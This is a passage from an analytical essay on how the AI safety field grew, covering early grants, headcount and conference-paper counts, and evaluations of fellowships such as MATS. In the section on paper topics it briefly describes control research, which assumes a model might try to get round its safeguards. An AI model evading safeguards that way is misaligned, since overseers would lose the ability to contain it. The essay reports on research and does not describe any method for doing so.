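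About 300 researchers and groups then applied for a total of $105 million. In July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, including $1.5 million for a policy centre under Bostrom. Thirty-two of the grants were for research projects, with an average of about $150,000 each, and university researchers led 25 of those. Topics included learning human values by watching what people do, autonomous weapons, and threats from AI to the financial system. As in nanotechnology, some applicants could probably describe their existing work in the language of the call, so the number of applications does not necessarily show that 300 groups were eager to change subject.

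Open Philanthropy had made the risks of AI a priority in March 2015. It followed the competition closely and added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise be rejected. The organisers had to spend $2 million of Musk's donation in each of three years, and the extra money let them fund shorter projects and still use the full donation.

In a published account of its grant, Open Philanthropy said the extra projects were very unlikely to have won money from this competition without its help, though some were fairly likely to have found it elsewhere. It also wanted the competition to go well so that talented academics would not be discouraged. The process had flaws. The organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why few of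 the funded projects dealt with deep learning, the technique later used to build ChatGPT.

Warren Weaver had likewise expected too much from proteins, and in both cases some of the people involved were more useful than the plan. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000, and Jacob Steinhardt, at Stanford, received $88,050 for a summer programme. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications. In 2016 these three, with Chris Olah and two others, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the risks in terms that machine-learning researchers already used. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that has to learn about its surroundings without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Researchers could work on the paper's problems even if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

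At least six people funded in that first round later led groups that appear in a 2025 count of the field: Christiano, Steinhardt, Stuart Russell, Owain Evans, Vincent Conitzer and Katja Grace. Most were already interested in the subject, so the grants may have helped keep them in it more than they brought them in. Most of the other project leaders are not named in that count. Some may still do relevant work under another label, but a single grant does not seem to have turned many established professors into full-time safety researchers.

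### Companies, ChatGPT and governments

Open Philanthropy soon made much larger grants. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.

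Field-builders therefore helped create the safety teams at AI companies, but the companies also had commercial reasons to want them. A business that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and to refuse to help with crimes, whether or not anyone there worries about human extinction.

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. It let people who had never thought about AI see what it could do, and drew many of them into AI safety. Field-builders did not plan this, but safety researchers had helped to make the product. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, had shown how to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used this method to turn a program that continued text into an assistant that answered questions. ChatGPT was still mostly an outside cause of the field's growth,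 because Google and others were working on similar systems and would probably have released one before long.

Governments reacted quickly. Britain set up a taskforce in 2023 that became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. Officials wanted advice because the public was alarmed, but earlier private funding affected whom they could ask. In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute. Foundations had similarly paid for the bioethics expertise that Congress later used.

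### Counting the people

The most detailed count of people is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese had earlier estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy research. For 2025 he estimated a total of about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

To make these estimates, he searched for organisations working on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, and noted when each began. He then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and guessed how many people worked full time on safety. For large companies he relied on research agendas and published work, and estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

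A reader noticed that he had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. He replaced these with a single entry of 30. The revised version, which he posted on LessWrong, has 629 technical FTEs, down from 645. Of these, 604 are at organisations still active in 2025. The non-technical total rose from 489 to 500 after he added a few organisations. These corrections hardly affect the rounded totals.

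The growth rate is much less certain, because the two counts do not cover the same people. The technical count for 2022 included about 80 people under "other", such as independent researchers and students, and the 2025 list has no such category. McAleese also estimated the field's size in past years by assuming that every organisation on the 2025 list had always had its present staff. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on which figures are compared. Its last two rows are calculated from his lists.

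| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two counts as he made them | 277 | 604 | 2.2 times |
| Leaving out "other" in 2022 | 197 | 604 | 3.1 times |
| Projecting the 2025 list back to 2022 | 386 | 604 | 1.6 times |

The projection probably makes growth look too slow, since organisations tend to start small. Leaving out "other" may make it look too fast, because some people who were independent researchers in 2022 have since joined organisations on the list. Doubling is a reasonable guess between the two. But McAleese's 95% range for 2022 was 99 to 558, so even the count for a single year is uncertain.

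The non-technical total depends more on how broadly AI safety is defined. Ten organisations on the 2025 list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, existed before 2022 but were not named in the earlier count. Together they have 107 FTEs, about a quarter of the apparent increase. These people were already part of the field under the broad definition, and some of them may still fall outside the narrow one. Someone at a Cambridge centre with 25 FTEs on the list commented that perhaps only a quarter of its work was about the risks of very advanced AI.

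Many other people are missing from the list. A researcher at Russell's centre told McAleese that it had about 18 technical FTEs, but the list has 10. Chinese research groups are mostly absent, as are academics who work on safety but neither call it that nor belong to a safety organisation. One reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen at each revision, as he found people who had already been working on the subject. If that continues, the true current figure is 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

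Safety staff at companies are especially hard to count. Olson (March 2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Yet OpenAI reportedly has around 200 safety staff, while McAleese's two lists include 25 people there. A company may count everyone who works on content filters or account security, while McAleese tried to include only people who work full time on safety research or governance.

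No comparable count for 2026 has appeared, though there are signs of further growth. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports an estimate by two field-building organisations that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Fellows are temporary, so this figure can't be compared directly with the size of the whole field, which is about half as large. If each fellow stayed for three months, they would amount to 500 FTEs, and many would then leave or go back to other work.

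Field-builders can take some encouragement from the dates in McAleese's table. Of the technical groups and organisations he lists, 23 began in 2021 or 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The wave of new organisations therefore started before ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022. Other outside causes may have helped, such as the 2020 release of GPT-3, an earlier language model that impressed many researchers. Governments also account for some of the later growth. The British, American and EU bodies have 135 FTEs on the two lists, nearly a fifth of the total increase since 2022.

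### Counting the papers

Papers give a different view because they include work by people who have never been involved with a safety organisation. In 2026 a team with a small grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019.

| Conference year | Safety's share of the total | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
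|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which takes place late in the year, so the final number of safety papers will be higher. The share may not change much, since it has been similar at all three conferences.

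The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, about when ChatGPT should have begun to have its full effect. Researchers submit papers several months before a conference. Papers at ICLR 2023 had been submitted before ChatGPT was released, and researchers had less than six months after its release to write for NeurIPS 2023. The 2024 conferences were the first for which everyone had most of a year to write papers after the release. By then researchers could also download capable language models and experiment on them directly, which they could not do with ChatGPT.

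A language model did the classifying. It read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the risks of the most advanced systems and of systems with the wrong goals
- truthfulness, reliability and explaining what a system does
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The team admits that the boundary of the safety class is fuzzy. A paper on why chatbots invent facts could count as safety or as truthfulness, and a method for looking inside a neural network could count as safety or as explanation. Anyone can check the decisions, because the team published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for each paper.

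Random labelling mistakes are unlikely to have created the trend. The model labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so even if all nine were errors, it wrongly labelled at most one paper in 300 as safety. At that rate across all papers from 2025, about 41 of the 744 labelled as safety would be mistakes.

A change in vocabulary is a more serious problem. In 2019 researchers were already presenting dozens of papers at these conferences on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system, such as a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that the system labels it a gibbon. The classifier must have put nearly all of these papers in other classes. If the same researcher now studies prompts that trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, the paper is much more likely to count as safety. The subject has changed in an important way, but the mathematics may be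 similar, and the researcher may not feel that they have entered a new field. Someone could estimate how much of the growth is of this kind by comparing the methods, as well as the abstracts, in papers by researchers who published in both periods.

The count also misses workshop papers, reports, blog posts and papers the conferences rejected, which make up a large part of safety research. It is a better measure of how far AI safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the work done by the people McAleese counted.

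### Whether the mainstream needed the builders

From 2022 to 2025, the number of technical FTEs in McAleese's count roughly doubled, while the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Part of the difference arises because the conferences accepted about 2.5 times as many papers of all kinds, so safety's share rose about sixfold. Still, twice as many people writing at the 2022 rate would have produced only about 96 safety papers in 2025. The people in that count may have become more productive, or more willing to publish at conferences, but hardly enough to write the other 650.

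The team's check of who was behind each paper supports this. The team searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the main AI companies, and had a language model confirm each match. The team found such a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could get. Papers with a connection had increased 30-fold, while papers without one had increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

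Nine papers are too few to give a reliable share for 2019, so the total for all years is more useful. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a connection. The share was about a third before 2026 and fell to 16% in 2026. The team thinks it missed about 10% of the connections to organisations, but including them would raise the 2026 figure by only a point or two.

Authors thanked Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) in 120 safety papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The next were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. The 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers, but this share understates Open Philanthropy's role because authors at an organisation it funds may not mention it. However, a paper that acknowledges a grant might have been written without it.

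The other 804 papers have two possible explanations. Field-builders may have identified the problems, developed early methods and trained some of the first researchers, which gave mainstream researchers work to build on when language models became important. Or mainstream researchers may have taken up safety even without field-builders once models became capable, because anyone who works with a chatbot soon finds that it can mislead people or do things its makers did not intend.

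80,000 Hours credits advanced language models with some of the field's growth, but doubts that it would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. It cites a survey by the field's largest funder, in which over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their career path. But 80,000 Hours is itself a field-builder, and its evidence is mostly about people who belong to the AI safety community. Someone outside that community, such as a professor in Seoul who began to study chatbot jailbreaks in 2024, might never have heard of any of these projects.

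The evidence from the papers' topics is mixed. The largest group, with 657 papers, is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Olah and others at OpenAI and Anthropic did a lot to make it popular, which supports the view that builders prepared the way. But interpretability also attracts people who are just curious about how the models work. The next largest groups are on training models to behave as people want and on defending them against attack, which any company would pay for. Only 9 papers are on control, which is limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to get round its safeguards. Control came from a safety organisation, Redwood Research, and makes little sense to someone who isn't worried that a model might do that. The mainstream seems to have taken up the parts of AI safety that are useful even to people who don't share its original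 worry. But control is also quite new, and much of the work on it appears outside these conferences.

The same collection of papers could provide a better test, because the classifier also counted papers on fairness and on truthfulness and reliability, subjects that the rise of language models affected too. If research on truthfulness grew as steeply after 2023 without a comparable effort to build it up, capable models were probably enough to produce this kind of growth. If safety research grew much faster, the case that deliberate community building contributed would be stronger, though public alarm about AI could explain part of the difference.

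Career histories would also help. For a random sample of the 804 papers, someone could check whether the first author or their supervisor had ever taken a safety course, held a fellowship or worked with someone who had. Most of these links would not appear in the acknowledgments, since people rarely thank a reading group they joined as students.

Citations could then show whether the newcomers use the earlier researchers' work. The most relevant citations would be those where newcomers took their problem or method from work that a safety organisation or funder supported before 2023, rather than those in an introductory list of related work. The team that classified the papers has suggested analysing citations between the two groups as a next step. This would also help show whether the groups form one research community, because hundreds of people can write about the safety of language models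 without reading anything by the people who spent twenty years trying to start the field.

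## Surveys and evaluations of AI safety training programmes

People who enter AI safety through a training programme usually meet others already working in the field, because introductions are much of what these programmes offer. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has a team for this kind of work that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Most public evidence about the programmes' results comes from that team and the programmes themselves. They have often asked participants how their careers went but have published almost nothing about similar people who didn't take part.

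### From a reading group to a job

One common route into AI safety research begins at a university. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety team and made most of his close friends there. In a hot tub on a retreat, he started talking to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Kaufman then won a place on MATS, a research fellowship, which he spent at Redwood, and he stayed on afterwards. He thinks he would probably not have his job without that conversation.

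Student groups depend heavily on whoever is running them that year, and 80,000 Hours warns that they easily fall apart without strong organisers. Kairos funds and advises these groups, and trains organisers through its Pathfinder Fellowship. Most of those fellows have so far gone into research rather than organising.

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, mostly online, for people who may not know anyone in the field. Participants read set material and discuss it with a facilitator, and some then apply for fellowships or jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. This is hard to reconcile with McAleese's estimate that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Either BlueDot has taught most of the field, or it counts many jobs that he leaves out.

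MATS takes far fewer people and gives each of them much more support. Stanford students started it as a part-time project, and it had trained 446 fellows by the time it was recruiting for summer 2026. Each fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on research under a mentor, who often works at an AI company or a safety organisation. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

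Applicants first fill in a general form. A language model screens out those who clearly fall short and grades the remaining applications. In the largest track, experimental research, half the score is for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. People who get through this stage apply to particular mentors, who may set tests or hold interviews before ranking them. The table combines figures from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* with the number of acceptances in MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

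| Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted | 108 | 4.9% |

MATS reports that over 80% of fellows receive a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. Someone in the cohort that began on 28 September 2026 could therefore still be a fellow in December 2027. MATS is also moving to three cohorts a year.

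Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) let researchers at different stages, and small organisations, work near one another. Constellation also runs a fellowship, a visitors' programme and workshops. Offices have no graduates to track, so the evidence for their effects is mostly personal recollection. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, mentions the chance to visit Constellation as one important influence. If the findings from the Paris laboratories apply here, much of the benefit comes from first meetings, and a steady flow of visitors may be more useful than filling the office with permanent tenants.

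The same people often help run several of these programmes. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, also co-founded LISA, sits on its board, advises another fellowship and distributes grants. This is normal in a small field, but it leaves few well-informed people who can judge a programme from outside.

### What the alumni figures leave out

MATS says that 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. In one call for applicants, MATS specifies that this covers only people who finished before 2025. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes and also found about 80% still in the field, though he describes the figure as a rough indication. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so some people may be moving from one training programme to another without finding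 a permanent job.

In late 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey about what the programme had done for them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS concludes that connections and credentials were more important than skills, which is true only if the last three answers are combined. This matters because a fellow with new skills can do work that nobody else would have done, whereas a better CV may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound, since successful alumni are more likely to reply.

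*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. Thomas-Walters is a professional evaluator with no stake in any of them. None of the programmes had published a comparison with non-participants, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it asked.

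AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded programmes in the audit, was the only one to publish a full external assessment. Kidd replied that the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be good, but outsiders can't check or learn from them.

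### The funder's survey

Coefficient Giving has published some of its evidence. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, argued in 2026 that capacity-building is still "massively underrated". When she joined in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical research and capacity-building. She moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team was having several times as much impact, perhaps ten times.

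In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team funded. People named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Eleven per cent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

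If only 5% had named any of the funder's programmes, it would have been hard to argue that those programmes had done much to build the field. Respondents also remembered particular groups and conversations as turning points, which supports Bergal's view that careers are not too chaotic to influence.

But the team chose respondents because they were already in the field or close to it. This left out students who attended the same reading groups and went into other careers, so the survey can't be used to estimate how often a group changes somebody's career. Bergal also points out that her team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that respondents may have thought of the team's grantees because they knew who was asking. Some may also have hoped for a grant.

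The survey is also a poor guide to current spending. It mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, and five named the online AI safety course that BlueDot came to run. Both organisations are now among the team's biggest grantees. The survey's evidence is strongest for student groups and careers advice.

An influence can be important to someone who would have reached the field anyway. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says a fellowship and a career grant started his career much faster, but he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless. Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and spent years preparing for safety research. He joined MATS only in 2023, and says Apollo Research, which he then founded, would not exist without it. Neel Nanda,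 now at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at a trading firm before he tried a year of safety internships. Bergal says she chose these stories partly for their success, but they show that a programme can speed up a career, redirect it or make it possible. The percentage of people who name an influence does not distinguish between these effects.

### The multiplier

The usual argument for field-building is that it multiplies a person's work. In Bergal's version, you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life, which nearly doubles what you would achieve alone. The gain depends on how good your own research would have been, how good your friend's is, and whether your friend would have joined anyway.

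A hypothetical fellowship shows how much each condition matters. Running one cohort takes eight person-years of work from staff and mentors who could otherwise have done research. Forty fellows then get safety jobs and stay for five years each. Those who would have entered the field anyway start six months sooner. The table gives the gain in person-years of research.

| Would have come anyway | From new people | From earlier starts | Total | Total if others would have filled half the jobs equally well |
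|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 110 | 55 |
| 80% | 40 | 16 | 56 | 28 |
| 95% | 10 | 19 | 29 | 14.5 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Even in the worst case, the fellowship gains ten years of research for the eight it uses, so the multiplier argument can hold despite considerable doubt about the counterfactual. It is less robust if several doubts are justified at once. If a new researcher's year is worth half as much as a year of their teachers' time, the worst case yields the equivalent of only five years, and even the row above yields less than eight. The example also leaves out money and whatever the fellows would have done in another career.

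80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot, which has a staff of seven. If its courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in AI safety jobs only 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. Both the 10% and the assumption that nobody as good would otherwise have filled each job are guesses.

Some data on MATS are relevant to the guess. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the alumni who answered said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Those answers cover too wide a range of probabilities to put into the table, since "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway. But being willing to do MATS unpaid doesn't show that someone could have managed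 without a mentor.

### Too many recruiters, too few mentors

Bergal's case for capacity-building concerns only the next people whom research and policy organisations would hire. It therefore avoids a problem with the broader multiplier argument, which would leave nobody to do the research if everybody followed it. At present, the field seems to have too few people in capacity-building relative to research. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate of only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work, compared with the 2,000 or so research fellows expected in 2026. When the think tank IAPS advertised a policy fellowship, thousands applied, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

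Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal but puts more emphasis on researchers spending part of their time on capacity-building. Splitting time this way seems wise for anything involving supervision, because people who have stopped doing research may become worse at judging it.

A shortage of mentors is a more serious limit. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued that the field mainly lacked "research leads", people who can choose a problem and explain why solving it would reduce the danger. Kidd considered engineers and other contributors relatively easy to train or hire. He proposed to train leads through close mentoring within a group of peers, because experienced researchers know much that they have never written down. Polanyi thought this kind of apprenticeship was essential to science. It also requires many mentors, and MATS has about 100 for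 some 120 fellows in each cohort.

If each of the 2,000 fellows in 2026 needed two hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, mentoring would take 48,000 hours, about what 27 people work in a year. A field with hundreds of experienced researchers could easily spare that. If only 50 people can supervise well, the mentoring would take more than half of their working year.

### Recruits who help to build more powerful AI

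Skills that help make AI safe often also help make it more capable, and companies pay well for them. Readers of Bergal's post on LessWrong argued about how much harm this does. One defended the programmes with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

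But an improved ratio may not improve safety. In this example the capabilities side also grows by 5%, and if dangerous systems arrive sooner as a result, the larger safety field has less time to prepare. Another reader added that some safety research makes AI systems more useful, so even people in safety jobs may speed up development.

The real proportions look much better than the invented ones. In the 2024 survey, 49% of MATS alumni were working or interning on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities, a ratio of 35 to 1. A commenter from MATS gave a ratio of 8 to 1 from its later career records. The difference might reflect a real change, or alumni who had gone into capabilities may have been less inclined to answer the survey. The commenter also guessed that one new safety researcher might offset 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten. Nobody has measured this offset, though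 a programme's value depends almost entirely on it. On either guess, almost any programme would be worth running, including one that sent most of its graduates into capabilities work.

A broader accusation is that people worried about AI risk helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that field-building has therefore done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits the same way, including a long public record of concern about AI. He still thought it plausible that the net effect was negative. Bergal thinks that without the movement the world would face the same risks less prepared. She adds that so much money and interest now go into AI that today's programmes can hardly speed it up further. I find her second point more convincing than her first, because it doesn't depend on judging twenty years of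 history.

Some recruits may also be leaving work where they were already useful. One reader had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to move to AI regardless of their experience. Others replied that the field needs managers, communicators and policy people as well as researchers, and that many capable people wrongly count themselves out. Both could be true. A programme that judges itself by how many people it places in AI safety has little reason to find out which applies to a particular applicant.

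### The last person in and the first person out

Every selective programme already has a possible comparison group in the applicants it nearly accepted. If applicants just below the admission cutoff are about as good as those just above it, later differences between them are probably due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) used it on all 35 public universities in Texas. Applicants who barely got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those who barely missed out, and eventually earned 8% more.

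Thomas-Walters proposes doing the same for AI safety programmes, with full-time safety work 18 months after the decision as the main outcome. Selection does seem noisy enough near the line. In an analysis of its own cohorts, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts a coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. (People who get in tend to have similar scores, which makes any test look less predictive.)

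At MATS, a numerical score decides which applicants reach the mentors, but comparing applicants just above and just below that cutoff would show almost nothing about the fellowship's effect. Mentors hardly ever rank anyone from the bottom tenth or so of the applicants who reach them, so someone just above the cutoff is barely more likely to become a fellow than someone just below it. The better comparison is on each mentor's list, between the last person to get an offer and the first to miss one.

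In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on the waiting list. Suppose 80% of the last people admitted and 60% of those on the waiting list were in safety jobs 18 months later. A study would need about 80 people in each group, slightly more than one cohort's waiting list, to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 300 people in each group, or five waiting lists. With three cohorts a year, MATS could collect that many in under two years. Smaller programmes would have to pool their records.

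According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and some rejected applicants will get in later or join another fellowship. The study would therefore measure only what a place on MATS adds to the next best option, which is less than what all the programmes add together.

Comparing the last people admitted with the first people rejected could also show a gain where the field has gained nothing. If the last person admitted takes a job that the first person rejected would otherwise have got, the two groups differ by one job but the field is no larger. To check this, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to doing so, reporting 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

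Kidd defends MATS as a way to speed up the strongest applicants, not as the only way into the field. He resists choosing fellows by lottery because weaker ones might waste the best mentors' time. Comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected avoids that problem because it doesn't change who gets in, and the time until someone's first safety job would measure acceleration directly. This design is less useful for studying exceptional fellows. Hobbhahn was presumably not close to the admission cutoff, and if most of a programme's value comes from a few people like him, a study of its most marginal fellows will miss that value.

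None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published such a study, and many probably don't treat near misses as a separate group. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticises organisations for often sending the same rejection letter to applicants they would gladly have taken and to those who were nowhere near ready.

### When AI systems do safety research

Training takes a long time to produce results, and the people now in training may have less time than earlier recruits did. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that half of those who started on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. This reader expected AI to match top experts around 2028 and would already spend less on introducing newcomers. The concern was no longer hypothetical by August 2026, when Anthropic had automated researchers, AI systems that do safety research.

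Bergal replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, and that short timelines mainly weaken the case for programmes aimed at high-school students. Publications suggest a somewhat longer delay for research. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 37 of the 46 alumni of one earlier cohort had published at least one paper, compared with only 12 of 87 in a cohort that had had about six months to publish. Papers lag behind the work, and a fellow can be useful to a team well before publishing anything.

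Suppose 80% of the invented fellowship's fellows would have entered the field anyway, and AI systems make their work redundant early, so they work for two years instead of five. The gain from new people falls from 40 years of work to 16, while the gain from earlier starts remains 16. The fellowship still produces a net gain, but half its value now comes from speeding up people who would have entered anyway. A shorter horizon therefore favours programmes like MATS over introductory courses, and makes a six-month delay in someone's training matter much more.

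Another reader thought the worry was misplaced because very little of the field's impact comes from research. This reader thought it more important to help people understand the situation and to help governments and companies coordinate. Automated researchers would not make that work redundant, at least not directly. If this reader is right, the 2,000 research fellowships and 300 non-research ones planned for 2026 look like the wrong mix.

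Of the two roles Kidd distinguishes, leads and contributors, automated researchers will presumably take over the contributors' work first, such as running experiments that someone else has designed. The field would then need more people who can choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong. But people have usually learned this in a few years as contributors under a good researcher, and a fellow who supervises AI systems from the first week may never get that practice.

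## Studies of how the AI safety community thinks and whom it leaves out

Researchers learn largely from the people around them which experiments are worth doing and which objections need an answer. In AI safety, many of those people went through the same few programmes, read the same forums and depend on the same funders. This makes it easier for them to work together, but they may also share mistakes that nobody around them is likely to notice. Sociologists, computer scientists, journalists and people inside the field have looked for signs of such mistakes.

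### An epistemic culture

An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group of experts decides what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who produced evidence in very different ways. Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety, asking how the community's social, intellectual and organisational practices keep it going. They closely read and interpreted the community's own output, but did not try to measure how common each practice was.

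They trace the origins of three ideas: effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) and AI safety itself. They then describe four channels through which the community passes on its ideas and produces new ones:

- online community-building, which includes careers advice as well as web forums
- forecasts of how AI will develop
- research papers, some of which circulate on the same forums
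- prize competitions

They show how these work together by imagining a computer science student who joins a reading group, starts following the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student later realises that one community has influenced all these decisions and increasingly influences companies, journalists and politicians too. Adam Kaufman's real route from a Harvard reading group to Redwood Research began in much the same way.

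Ahmed and colleagues' main criticism is that the channels reinforce one another, which makes moral convictions hard to separate from factual claims. Someone might learn from a careers adviser that AI is the most important problem in the world, read forecasts by people who already agree, and then enter a competition judged by those same people. Ahmed and colleagues also worry about money and influence. In 2022 the Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations until his exchange went bankrupt later that year. By then members worked at AI companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could influence decisions about everyone else.

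A study of this kind can show that a practice exists and how it fits with others, but not how typical it is, because the researchers chose which examples to discuss. It also can't show that the community's beliefs are false. Medical students, for example, pick up beliefs from teachers and friends who share a moral purpose, and most of those beliefs are true. To find out whether a culture leads people astray, someone would have to compare its claims with what later happened. Forecasts are the easiest claims to start with because they have dates attached.

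The study also had a point of view. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's complaint that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Ahmed and several of her co-authors also studied how alignment researchers work, according to Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. Observing that work directly could test some of what they inferred from reading.

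Few people in the community seem to have responded to the study at length, and one early reader complained that they could not find its main point. A fuller reply could begin by pointing out that anyone can read the community's forums, and that some competitions have paid for criticism of the funder's own views. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risks from AI. But the funder of such a competition still chooses the question and the judges, so a critic who thinks the question is the wrong one has little reason to enter.

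### How far safety is from ethics

Much of the dispute over whom AI safety leaves out concerns AI ethics, the study of discrimination, loss of privacy and other mostly present-day harms from AI systems. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, builds on Ahmed and colleagues by calling safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. A 2022 White House document included protection from discrimination in its idea of a safe system, while a 2024 California bill was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so an AI model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

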